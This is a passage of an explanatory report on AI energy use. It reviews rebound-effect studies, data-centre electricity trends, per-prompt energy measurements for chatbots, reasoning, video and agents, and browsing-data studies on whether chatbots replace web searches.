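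The results depend heavily on the economy being modelled and the researchers' assumptions. A 5% efficiency improvement produced a rebound of over 130% in a model of Scotland and about 30% in one of the UK, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales. In the UK model, the rebound for electricity rose from 21% when labour supply hardly responded to wages to 47% when it responded readily. The results also depend on how easily firms can swap energy for labour and capital. Brockway and colleagues find only a "tenuous link" between the values modellers choose for this and the empirical evidence.

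Most of the models also leave out the cost of improving efficiency, which tends to make their rebound estimates too high. They leave out any savings other than energy from a new technology too, which lowers the estimates.

The other 12 studies include some odd results. One estimated rebounds ranging from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Another, covering 55 countries, found a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. Brockway and colleagues call their averages a "crude indicator", which seems right. They are struck by how many different methods produce large rebounds. However, several of the studies share the kind of production function Saunders used, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 33 independent measurements would be.

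In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) used a statistical model to predict American energy use, GDP and energy prices from the past values of all three. They then separated the movements the model failed to predict into independent shocks. One of these shocks changed energy use immediately but had little immediate effect on GDP or prices, and they interpreted it as a change in energy efficiency. They then traced energy use after that shock.

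In monthly data for 1992 to 2016, energy use recovered 78% of its initial fall within a year and 94% within two. After four years the rebound was 101%, with a 90% confidence interval of 91% to 110%. Quarterly data from 1973 gave 116% after four years, with a much wider interval of 81% to 138%. Adding measures of industrial production and the mix of fuels made little difference. In *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022) found rebounds of 78% to 101% after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. The two teams overlap, so the second study is not an independent check on the first.

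The method measures cause and effect only if that shock really is energy efficiency. Bruns and colleagues argue that it is, because it captures falls in energy use that GDP and prices do not explain. They criticise earlier statistical studies for measuring efficiency as energy use per unit of GDP, which already includes any rebound.

But the study's method cannot easily distinguish a rebound from a temporary shock. If a large steelworks closed for repairs and reopened a year later, energy use would fall and then return to normal, which would look like a rebound of about 100% even though nothing had become more efficient. A true efficiency gain would be expected to cause a rebound by making energy cheaper or the economy larger. The estimated effects on prices were mostly not statistically significant, and neither was the long-run effect on GDP. The study is therefore suggestive, but it does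 not show that efficiency saves no energy in the long run.

Bruns and colleagues point out two gaps in their method. It misses any rebound that happens at once, as when a carmaker uses a more efficient engine to build a heavier car. It also misses efficiency gains that arrive together with labour-saving technology, which may well describe AI. The estimates concern average improvements across an entire economy, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a better chip in a data centre.

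### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

The record for computing is shorter but more relevant to AI. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated data centres' global electricity use from the number of servers, storage drives and network devices in use and the power each draws. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances (separate programs or virtual machines running on servers) rose about 6.5-fold, while electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours.

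Several improvements made this possible. Typical servers came to use about a quarter as much electricity per computation, partly because they drew less power when idle. Virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several, raised the number of compute instances per server about fivefold. Storage drives needed roughly a ninth of the power per terabyte. Work also moved from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which use less electricity for cooling.

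If the efficiency gains had caused all the growth in computing, the formula would give a rebound of 107%, which is a slight backfire. But smartphones, online video and social media were spreading in those years for many other reasons. The true rebound depends on how much computing would have grown with 2010 technology.

| Computing in 2018 without the efficiency gains (2010 = 1) | Electricity it would have used (TWh) | Implied rebound |
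|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 194 | 107% |
| 1.5 | 291 | 65% |
| 2.0 | 388 | 44% |
| 3.0 | 582 | 23% |

Efficiency gains raised electricity use only if computing would have grown by less than 6% in eight years without them, which is hard to believe. The period is therefore good evidence that efficiency in computing does not always backfire, although the rebound could still have been large.

Some of those gains are difficult to repeat. Virtualisation worked so well because many servers were mostly idle, and a company can fill that spare capacity only once. Savings from cooling are limited too. Eliminating the 14% overhead in Epoch AI's cost estimate would lower an AI data centre's electricity use by only about 12%, so most of any further saving has to come from better chips and software.

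The flat period may also have ended before chatbots arrived. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, cite IEA figures in which growth in data-centre electricity use began to speed up in 2017, to 12% a year. They attribute this to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. The IEA used different methods from Masanet and colleagues, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

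### Working from home and streaming music

None of this answers the second question, which is whether a new digital service replaces enough older activity to offset its own energy use. Technology companies have often argued that it does. Rottenberg and colleagues describe the claim that growing emissions from computing are acceptable because, for instance, a video call can replace a flight. Working from home, the most closely studied case, does produce savings, but they are much smaller for people who do it only occasionally.

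*A systematic review of the energy and climate impacts of teleworking* (Hook, Court and colleagues, 2020) covers 39 studies. Twenty-six found that working from home reduced energy use, and eight found an increase or no effect. The more thorough studies, which counted non-work travel and home energy use, generally found smaller savings.

In *Climate mitigation potentials of teleworking are sensitive to changes in lifestyle and workplace rather than ICT usage*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2023) added up the emissions from American office workers' travel, home and office energy, and digital devices. Working from home full-time cut the carbon footprint of a person's work by more than half. Two to four days a week cut it by 11% to 29%, and one day by only 2%. Someone who works from home one day a week skips that day's commute but may drive to the shops and heat the house, while the employer still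 heats the office. The electricity for laptops and video calls had little effect on the footprint.

A car commute uses so much energy that even a quite inefficient digital service could replace it and still save energy overall. Music streaming is different because it largely replaced downloads and discs, which already used fairly little energy. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated in *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* that every 137 additional Spotify streams displaced one track sale. Streaming also displaced some piracy.

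The estimate of one lost sale per 137 streams, though careful, does not show how much streaming added to total listening, because people play a track they have bought many times. If a typical buyer would have played the track 50 times, then 137 streams replaced 50 plays, and the other 87 were either new listening or a substitute for something else, such as the radio.

Brennan and Devine (2020) estimated the overall result for the United States in *The Cost of Music*. The recording industry's use of plastic fell from 61 million kilograms in 2000, when CDs dominated, to 8 million in 2016. Over the same period, greenhouse gas emissions from making, storing and transmitting recorded music rose from 157 million kilograms to between 200 and 350 million. The range is wide because routers draw almost as much power when nobody is listening, which makes it hard to decide how much of a network's electricity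 to assign to music.

If the estimate is roughly right, streaming replaced most of the old product and emissions still rose. Listeners got much more music, so this is not necessarily a bad outcome, but streaming did not save energy. A chatbot that replaces a web search or a template letter is closer to this case than to working from home, because the older tools use little energy to begin with.

### Which features do chatbots share?

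Rebound was highest where people had wanted much more of a service than they could afford. Victorian households wanted more light, whereas American drivers in 2000 could mostly go where they liked. Chatbots serve both kinds of demand. The tenant writing to her council has only so many complaints to make, so cheaper letters will not lead her to send many more. But plenty of people would like a tutor, a lawyer or a programmer and cannot pay for one, and a chatbot can do some of that work. Their demand may be closer to the demand for gas light in the 1860s.

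The size of the rebound also depends on energy's share of the cost. Fuel was most of the running cost of a gas lamp, so a more efficient lamp made light much cheaper. Fuel is a smaller share of the cost of driving if the value of the driver's time is included. Electricity is a small part of the price of a token, so a chip that only uses less power should cause little rebound, while one that also does more work for the same money should cause more.

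Cheap light also created new uses, such as evening classes and night shifts, which kept demand growing long after people had enough light for their chores. A more efficient car mostly makes the same trips cheaper. Chatbots look much more like lighting, because companies keep adding them to email, search engines and office software. The history of data centres shows that new uses need not raise energy use if efficiency keeps pace, but data centres have already made some of the easiest savings.

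Time is probably the firmest limit on ordinary chatbot use, because someone has to type each prompt and read each reply. It limits extra driving too. At Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a short exchange, a person who sent one message a minute for eight hours would use 288 watt-hours, about as much as a 2-kilowatt heater uses in nine minutes. Agents aren't limited in this way, because nobody has to read each step and one person can leave several running overnight. The low rebound for cars is therefore a reasonable guide to chatbot use by people, but a poor guide to the use of software that runs by itself.

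## Measured energy of a prompt, a search and simpler tools

Most published figures for an ordinary chatbot reply fall between 0.2 and 0.6 watt-hours. Agents can use hundreds of times as much, and the figures for lighter tools are old or missing. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things.

### Google's measurement

The most detailed company figure is in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, all at Google, report that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They metered the machines that run Gemini, added up the energy over at least a day and divided it by the number of prompts.

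| Part of the data centre | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips answering prompts | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Many studies measure only the energy used by the chips. When the Google team did the same, using only the company's most efficient data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours. The team suggests multiplying a chip-only measurement by about 1.7 to cover everything in the table.

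The 0.24 watt-hour figure leaves out the user's device, the internet outside Google's network and model training. It also doesn't cover pictures or video (Axios, *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, 2025).

The energy used to train a model belongs in the total for chatbots as a whole, because companies train models expecting millions of people to use them. It does not belong in the energy of the tenant's extra prompt, since writing one more letter does not require another training run.

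Numbers in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) give a rough figure for training energy per message. Training a model like GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 gigawatt-hours. Spread over nine months at a billion messages a day, that adds about 0.18 watt-hours to each message. The true share is probably larger, because Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing for experiments and unreleased models as for final training runs. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a short exchange includes a share of development energy, which partly explains why it is higher than Google's.

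*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the company Watershed, estimates that training accounts for 32% to 56% of the carbon footprint in its worked example. The share depends on how many tokens a model processes over its lifetime, and no developer of a leading model discloses that number.

### OpenAI's figure and two outside estimates

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at this figure. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton asks whether a query means one exchange or a whole conversation. News reports often compare Altman's average with Google's figure, which is a median.

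Epoch AI estimated, without any company data, that a GPT-4o reply uses about 0.3 watt-hours. It assumed that the model uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to produce each token. Each parameter needs two arithmetic operations per token, so a 500-token reply takes about 100 trillion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed that it manages about a tenth of that in practice, so the reply occupies one chip for about a second. The chip draws around 1,050 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, which comes to 0.29 watt-hours over that second.

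Epoch AI acknowledges that other assumptions could give estimates from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, so its close agreement with the company figures may be partly luck. But Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, also estimated 0.31 watt-hours. The team, all Microsoft employees, simulated large models with public designs, using published data on how fast they run. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours.

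Earlier laboratory tests often gave much higher numbers because they ran one request at a time. A chip must read the whole model from memory to produce each token, but one reading can serve many users at once. Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that a server writing for 32 people splits the energy used for that reading 32 ways. For one mid-sized model, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 watt-hours per query on a busy server, while a test without this sharing gave about 1.0. They conclude that such tests overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

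### What the median hides

Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average and found the one that handled the middle prompt. Its median of 0.24 watt-hours is that model's average, not the energy of the middle prompt itself. If 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40% to a large one averaging 5, the median would still be 0.24, but the mean would be 2.1. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but calculating total energy use requires multiplying the mean by the number of prompts.

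This also makes it harder to interpret Google's report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies a starting point of about 8 watt-hours. The company attributes most of the fall to better models, including smaller ones trained to imitate larger ones. If Google moved most prompts from a large model to a small one, the median would drop sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. That would still save electricity, but partly by giving users a different product.

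Oviedo and colleagues show that multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can underestimate total use. At the median of 0.31 watt-hours each, a billion queries a day would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours. Their simulation gives 0.73 gigawatt-hours, because some replies are much longer than the median and because networking and spare machines add 31%. When they make one query in ten a long reasoning task, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Those long queries use about 60% of the electricity, but the median energy per query hardly changes.

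### Reasoning, long documents and video

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by chips running 46 models under realistic loads. An ordinary chat reply used 0.05 watt-hours on average, and a reply that involved reasoning through a difficult problem used 1.3 watt-hours, about 25 times as much. The reasoning replies contained ten times as many tokens. Each token also took more energy, because long replies fill the chip's memory, so it can serve fewer users at once.

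That comparison changes the task as well as the type of reply. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) gave models the same questions with their "thinking" mode on and off, and found that thinking used about 3.7 times as much energy. This result better indicates how energy use changes when a company turns on reasoning for questions that people already ask, although the study used test questions rather than letters to a council. Models scored highest with thinking on, but in each of three size classes a model without it scored within five points of the top while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

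The same study found that two models with nearly identical token counts could differ 23-fold in energy, so token counts are a poor way to compare models. Among models that scored above 80% on a competition mathematics test, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of chip energy, depending on the model and hardware. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests that energy per successful task may be a more meaningful measure than energy per token. It would also suit comparisons with lighter tools, since the tenant could discard three low-energy replies and still need her template.

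Long inputs can use more energy than long answers. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, takes 2.5 watt-hours, and one with 100,000 takes almost 40. Measurements in *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp and Calatrava-Nicolas, 2026) show that part of the energy use grows with the square of the input length, because the model compares each token with the others. Doubling the document therefore quadruples that part of the work. Estimates that add a fixed amount per token don't account for this. Most of the tenant's energy use would occur once, when she uploads the council's 200-page housing policy, because the company can store the processed text for her later questions.

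Generating video takes even more energy. In Chung and colleagues' tests, one clip took between 7 and 322 watt-hours of chip energy, depending on the model, the resolution and the number of frames. The most demanding clip used about as much energy as 1,000 ordinary prompts. Images took roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much energy as video, with a 20-fold difference between models.

### Agents

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026), a software developer, analyzed records of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the median session he typed five messages, but the agent made 24 requests and processed about 592,000 tokens. He estimates that this used 41 watt-hours, and that a typical working day with two or three agents running at once used about 1,300 watt-hours.

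The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar calculation in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026. Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent processed again before its next step.

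Neither man could measure the electricity. Both assumed that rereading a token takes a tenth of the energy of reading a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. Prices reflect business decisions as well as costs, so this assumption is weak. Hausfather therefore also tried 1% and 25%, which accounts for much of his range. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, almost 15 times Couch's, but it also processed about 17 times as many tokens. Both are heavy users, so their figures show how much energy agents can use but not how much is typical.

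*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports laboratory measurements in which an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. The chips sat idle while the agent ran other software, and the agent had to reread more text at each step. A commercial data centre can fill that idle time with other customers' requests, so 63 is probably close to a worst case.

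### Is a prompt ten times a search?

Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours for a web search dates from 2009. eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* reports that Urs Hölzle, a Google executive, gave it in response to a physicist's estimate that a typical search emitted 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Hölzle said the estimate was many times too high. His figure included work done before the search, such as building the index. Oviedo and colleagues know of no newer public figure and think this one probably overstates the energy a search uses today.

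The claim that a chatbot prompt uses ten times as much energy as a search is based on a 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours per prompt, compared with 0.3 watt-hours per search. Epoch AI traces the prompt estimate to a calculation by Alex de Vries, which was based on older chips and assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, far more than in most conversations. At 0.3 watt-hours, a prompt would use the same amount of energy as a search.

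But the claim that a prompt uses about as much energy as a search is no more reliable, because it compares a recent chatbot with search technology from 2009. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. If a search needed the same computing as in 2009 and only this efficiency gain applied, it would use 0.05 watt-hours, and a prompt would use as much as six searches. If search had become ten times more efficient, the old ratio of ten would be correct again, but only by coincidence.

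AI-written answers have also increased the electricity that some searches use. ZME Science notes that Google now puts these answers above the results of a great many searches. Generating them requires inference, which the 2009 figure does not cover. A prompt that replaces such a search saves more electricity than one that replaces a plain list of links, but nobody outside Google can say how much more. To break even on electricity, a 0.3 watt-hour prompt has to replace one search if a search uses 0.3 watt-hours, or six if a search uses 0.05.

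### Templates, spell-checkers and time at the laptop

Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for a template or a spell-checker, but a rough estimate needs only the power of the device and the time spent:

energy in watt-hours = power in watts × minutes / 60

Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts. The task times below are guesses, and the last row adds 0.3 watt-hours for one prompt.

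| Job | Minutes at the laptop | Sum | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a bill with the calculator | 0.33 | 50 × 0.33 / 60 | 0.3 |
| Running a spell-check and accepting corrections | 2 | 50 × 2 / 60 | 1.7 |
| Finding and adapting a template letter | 15 | 50 × 15 / 60 | 12.5 |
| Getting a letter from a chatbot and checking it | 4 | 50 × 4 / 60 + 0.3 | 3.6 |

On these numbers, writing the letter with the chatbot uses about 9 watt-hours less than writing it with the template, even though the template needs almost no computing. The laptop's screen and background electronics use most of the energy in both cases. Similarly, Hölzle wrote in 2008 that a personal computer used more energy during a search than Google did to answer it.

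The prompt saves electricity only if the tenant turns the laptop off, or lets it sleep, 11 minutes sooner. If she spends those minutes watching a film, the laptop uses as much as before and the prompt adds 0.3 watt-hours in the data centre. A fair comparison then counts only the extra electricity that the older program draws, since the laptop is on anyway. If a spell-checker makes the processor draw another 10 watts for two seconds, it uses about 0.006 watt-hours, roughly a fiftieth of a prompt.

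A local program uses less energy than a chatbot only if it does little computation. Adolf calculates that a powerful desktop computer running an AI model locally needs up to 2 watt-hours for a 500-token answer, several times as much as a data centre, because the energy used to read the model from memory serves only one user. A compressed model would need perhaps a third or a quarter as much energy.

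Dividing the energy of an AI task by 50 watts gives the laptop time it has to save.

| AI task | Watt-hours | Laptop time that uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.3 | 22 seconds |
| Long reasoning reply, as Oviedo and colleagues model it | 3.9 | 5 minutes |
| Couch's median agent session | 41 | 49 minutes |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 150 | 3 hours |

Saving 22 seconds is easy, so a short prompt can offset its own energy use whenever people switch off their computers earlier. A reasoning reply might too. An agent has to save much more time, and the developer's laptop usually stays on while the agent works. More time must also be saved on devices that draw less power. On a phone drawing 3 watts, an ordinary prompt would have to save six minutes.

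### Comparing AI with a human writer

Some comparisons count the person's emissions as well as the laptop's, and these favour AI by far larger margins. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson et al., 2024) estimates that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" takes a person's average yearly emissions from all causes, including food, heating and travel, and assigns a share to the hours spent writing. An American's 15 tonnes a year is about 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, so the paper attributes about 1.4 kilograms to the human page. For the AI page, it counts only the emissions from running the model and a share of those from training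 it.

The writer's 1.4 kilograms of emissions do not go away when a chatbot writes the page. The ratio also depends almost entirely on how much of a person's emissions the calculation assigns to the page. A median Gemini prompt emits 0.03 grams by Google's accounting, which credits the company for buying clean electricity. Dividing 1.4 kilograms by that figure gives a ratio above 40,000 without any change in how the writer lives.

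Tomlinson and co-authors have a partial answer, because they also compared AI with the writer's computer alone. A 75-watt laptop running for 50 minutes uses about 60 watt-hours, which they convert to 27 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, still more than they attribute to a page written by AI. This comparison is much fairer, since using a chatbot could save the laptop's electricity. But the writer still needs the laptop to type the prompt and check the page, and may keep it on afterwards. Tomlinson and co-authors acknowledge that AI cannot replace people in every task.

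Their method does suit estimates of how much a society emits for each page or picture it produces. If an illustrator who used to finish one picture a day finishes four with AI, emissions per picture fall by almost three-quarters. But the illustrator's own emissions for the day stay the same, and the AI's electricity use adds to them.

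## Browsing data and experiments on whether chatbots replace search

A chatbot prompt saves the energy of a web search only if the user would otherwise have run one. Several research teams have looked in browsing records for evidence that chatbots replace searches. New chatbot users seem to search less after about five months, but estimates of the drop range from zero to nearly 40%, and one team that had estimated a drop found none when it compared different households. Even the larger drops would save only a few watt-hours per household per week. Google has also put AI-written answers on ordinary search pages, so many people now use AI without opening a chatbot.

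### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers who study browsing records can't assign people to use a chatbot or not. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who take up new software may search more than others anyway. Comparing the same people before and after they start using a chatbot has another problem, because browsing also changes with holidays and school terms.

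Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose one household starts using ChatGPT in March and another starts in September. Between February and June, the March household's searches fall from 30 a week to 22, while the September household's fall from 28 to 26. The September household was not yet using ChatGPT, so its fall of two estimates how much the March household's searches would have fallen anyway. Subtracting two from the March household's fall of eight leaves six searches a week as the estimated effect of ChatGPT. The households' different starting levels do not matter because the method compares changes.

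People start using chatbots in different weeks, which economists call staggered adoption. Researchers compare each week's new users with people who have not started yet. They then average the results by time since adoption, so that everyone's fifth week, for example, is averaged together. The better versions of the method do not use earlier adopters as the comparison group, because their habits may still be changing.

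The method assumes that, without the chatbot, both groups' searches would have risen and fallen together. This is doubtful if people start using a chatbot because of something that also changes how much they search. A tenant might first try ChatGPT during a rent dispute with her council. She would probably search more during the dispute anyway, and less once it was over. The method would wrongly count both changes as effects of ChatGPT.

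### A fall in searches after five months

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used data from Comscore, which records the browsing of a large panel of Americans on desktop and laptop computers. Among 74,940 people who were active throughout the year from November 2022, they identified 2,041 adopters, defined as people who visited a chatbot at least once a week for three consecutive weeks.

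Adopters made about 33 searches a week before they started using chatbots. In the first three weeks, they made 18 more than the comparison group's trend would predict. Padilla and colleagues think this jump comes largely from their definition of adoption, which picks out weeks when people were at their computers a lot. There was no detectable change from week 3 to week 19. From week 20 to week 47, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7%.

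The 95% confidence interval around that fall runs from about 0.2 to 14 searches a week. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that searches fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The result passed several checks. It changed little when the researchers excluded the earliest adopters, and it disappeared, as it should, when they assigned adoption dates at random.

They also separated informational searches, made to find an answer, from navigational searches, such as typing "reddit" into Google to reach a known website.

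| Type of search | Per week before adoption | Change in weeks 20–47 | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% |
| Containing a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Long | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| A website's name plus other words | 1.5 | −0.4 | −27% |
| A website's name only | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% |

Padilla and colleagues conclude that informational searches fell and purely navigational ones did not. That makes sense, because chatbots in 2023 rarely provided links, but the last row of the table does not really show it. The estimated percentage fall in navigational searches is about as large as the others. It is statistically insignificant because people made too few of these searches to tell whether they held steady or fell by a third.

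The study's control for general computer use is also noisy. To separate the effect of chatbots from changes in how much people were online, the researchers adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which they expected chatbots not to affect. They estimate that those visits fell by 778 page requests a week in weeks 20 to 47, more than the average of 649, with a standard error of 825. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the control activity changed. Without the adjustment, the estimated fall in searches is larger, at 9.7 a week.

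The effect on energy use depends on what people do with the time they save, as well as on how much they search. Adopters' total browsing showed no detectable change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of about a quarter. Requests to websites outside the 500 most popular fell by 26%. People may have spent the time they saved on larger sites, which would be a small indirect rebound.

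### What happened when ChatGPT could search the web

The chatbots in that study mostly answered from what they had learned in training. In October 2024 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search, which searches the web before answering and so competes more directly with Google. It was available first to paying subscribers, then to free users with an account in December, and to people without an account in February 2025.

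OpenAI chose those dates, so they did not depend on any one household's needs. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026), a working paper from Bocconi University, uses them to study Comscore households from October 2024 to July 2025. It compares 3,882 households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor its competitor Claude. Weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo fell by 3.14, or 9.4%. From the twentieth week onwards, the average fall was 17.0%.

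The fall was smaller when the researchers compared ChatGPT users with each other. Users with an account gained access in December, seven weeks before those without one. Account holders' searches fell by 4.9% relative to those of the later group, or by 8.2% from week 20 onwards. Shi and colleagues took the difference from the main results as a sign that ChatGPT users differ from non-users in ways the main comparison had not accounted for. However, both groups had had access for months by week 20, so the 8.2% probably understates the long-run effect of access.

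A revised version of the paper, retitled *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, replaces these estimates. For the February launch, it compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but never ChatGPT. Gemini users are a better comparison group than non-users because they had also chosen to use an AI assistant. In this comparison, access to ChatGPT Search had no detectable effect on conventional searches, with an average change of 0.00 a week.

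The new estimate is zero, with a margin of error of roughly 3.7 searches in either direction, so it doesn't rule out the earlier fall of 3.14 or a rise of the same size. The revision shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group.

The effect may also differ between households. Among those that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week, searches fell by 3.71 a week, or 36%. Among heavier searchers, the estimate was a rise of 2.88 a week, too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. Light searchers more often end up at online tools and product pages, where a chatbot's answer can be enough, while heavy searchers are more often looking for a social media site, which a chatbot can't replace.

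Some of those online tools are themselves lighter tools. One example in the paper is Microsoft Math Solver, which works through equations. After the February launch, visits from search engines to websites of this kind fell by about 46%, but this was significant only at the 10% level. With another statistical method, the estimated fall was smaller and could have been zero. This is still some of the only evidence on whether chatbots replace simple software as well as searches.

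These figures can't be used to calculate a displacement rate, the number of searches avoided per prompt. Among light searchers, recorded ChatGPT use rose by only 0.109 sessions a week while searches fell by 3.71, which would imply, implausibly, that each extra session replaced 34 searches. Comscore's data capture very few conversations by people without an account, who are the group in question, so ChatGPT use probably rose by far more than 0.109 sessions. Existing sessions may also have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up.

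The revised paper also follows 1,008 households from the week they first took up ChatGPT, much as Padilla and colleagues did. Conventional searches rose by 8.8 a week in the first four weeks, then fell below the expected level. By weeks 20 to 30 they were down 13.8 a week, or 39%. The fall came sooner for households that started after February 2025, when ChatGPT Search was open to everyone. This is consistent with web access making ChatGPT a closer substitute for Google, but Shi and colleagues warn that people may take up ChatGPT when their need for information changes.

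### Studies that found no fall

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also used Comscore data, covering 4,394 people who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. The number of different websites they visited each week rose and stayed higher for the 12 weeks the study followed them. Their searches jumped at adoption and then gradually declined. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether search use changed in the long run, because the estimates for the later weeks are too noisy.

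In the browsing data, people also searched more in weeks when they used chatbots more. Weeks with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more searches than weeks with none. The most likely explanation is that people use every tool more when they have a lot to find out, so this correlation doesn't show that a chatbot visit causes the extra searches.

For a second dataset, Gholami and colleagues recruited 308 Americans from May 2025 to install software that recorded their browsing. Only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions involved a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. When people used both and switched from one to the other without switching back, 60% of the switches were from search to the chatbot and 40% were in the other direction. A tenant might search for her council's complaints page, then ask a chatbot to write the letter. The chatbot has not replaced that search,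 although without it she might have run a few more.

The marketing-software company Semrush reported that Americans who began using ChatGPT on a desktop computer in the first quarter of 2025 used Google more afterward, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Beyond the "Search" Box*. Their Google sessions rose from 10.5 a week in the 90 days before adoption to 12.6 in the 90 days after, and they added about five ChatGPT sessions. Semrush also tracked a control group of people who never used ChatGPT.

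People who never try ChatGPT may not have had the same reason to look for information as people who have just started using it, so they are a weak comparison group. Semrush also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells tools that help companies appear in Google's results. Its finding is still worth considering and resembles the early rise in the academic studies, but the commercial interest makes independent confirmation more valuable.

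### Why the results disagree

| Study | People started or gained access | Compared with | Time followed | Change in conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | Dec 2022 to late 2023 | Later adopters | Up to 47 weeks | −21.7% from week 20 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | People yet to adopt | 12 weeks | Brief rise, then unclear |
| Semrush | Early 2025 | People who never used ChatGPT | 90 days | 10.5 to 12.6 sessions a week |
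| Shi and colleagues, original version | Oct 2024 to Feb 2025 | Non-users | Over 20 weeks | −9.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, original version | Dec 2024 | Other ChatGPT users | Over 20 weeks | −4.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, revised, access | Feb 2025 | Gemini users | 25 weeks | None detected |
| Shi and colleagues, revised, adoption | Oct 2024 to mid-2025 | Later adopters | Up to 30 weeks | −39% in weeks 20–30 |

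Differences in how long each team followed people explain much of the disagreement. Gholami and colleagues stopped at 12 weeks and Semrush at about 13, and neither found a fall in search use. Padilla and colleagues saw a brief rise and then no change in the first 12 weeks, with a fall appearing only around week 20. Perhaps people need months to learn which questions a chatbot answers well, or perhaps early users double-check its answers on Google and later stop bothering.

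The studies also cover different products. The chatbots of 2023 could not look up a council's opening hours, so people still needed a search engine for anything current. By spring 2025, anyone could use ChatGPT to look up current information without an account. That should have led chatbots to replace more searches, and the earlier fall among people who adopted after February 2025 suggests it did.

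Estimates of whether chatbots replace search depend on the comparison group. Non-users may be people who rarely need to look things up online for work or personal interests. Later adopters are more similar to earlier ones, but they may start using a chatbot when they begin a new job or course, which can also change how much they search. Comparing existing ChatGPT users before and after ChatGPT added web search avoids this problem, but it measures only the effect of that feature and leaves out any searches that ChatGPT had already replaced.

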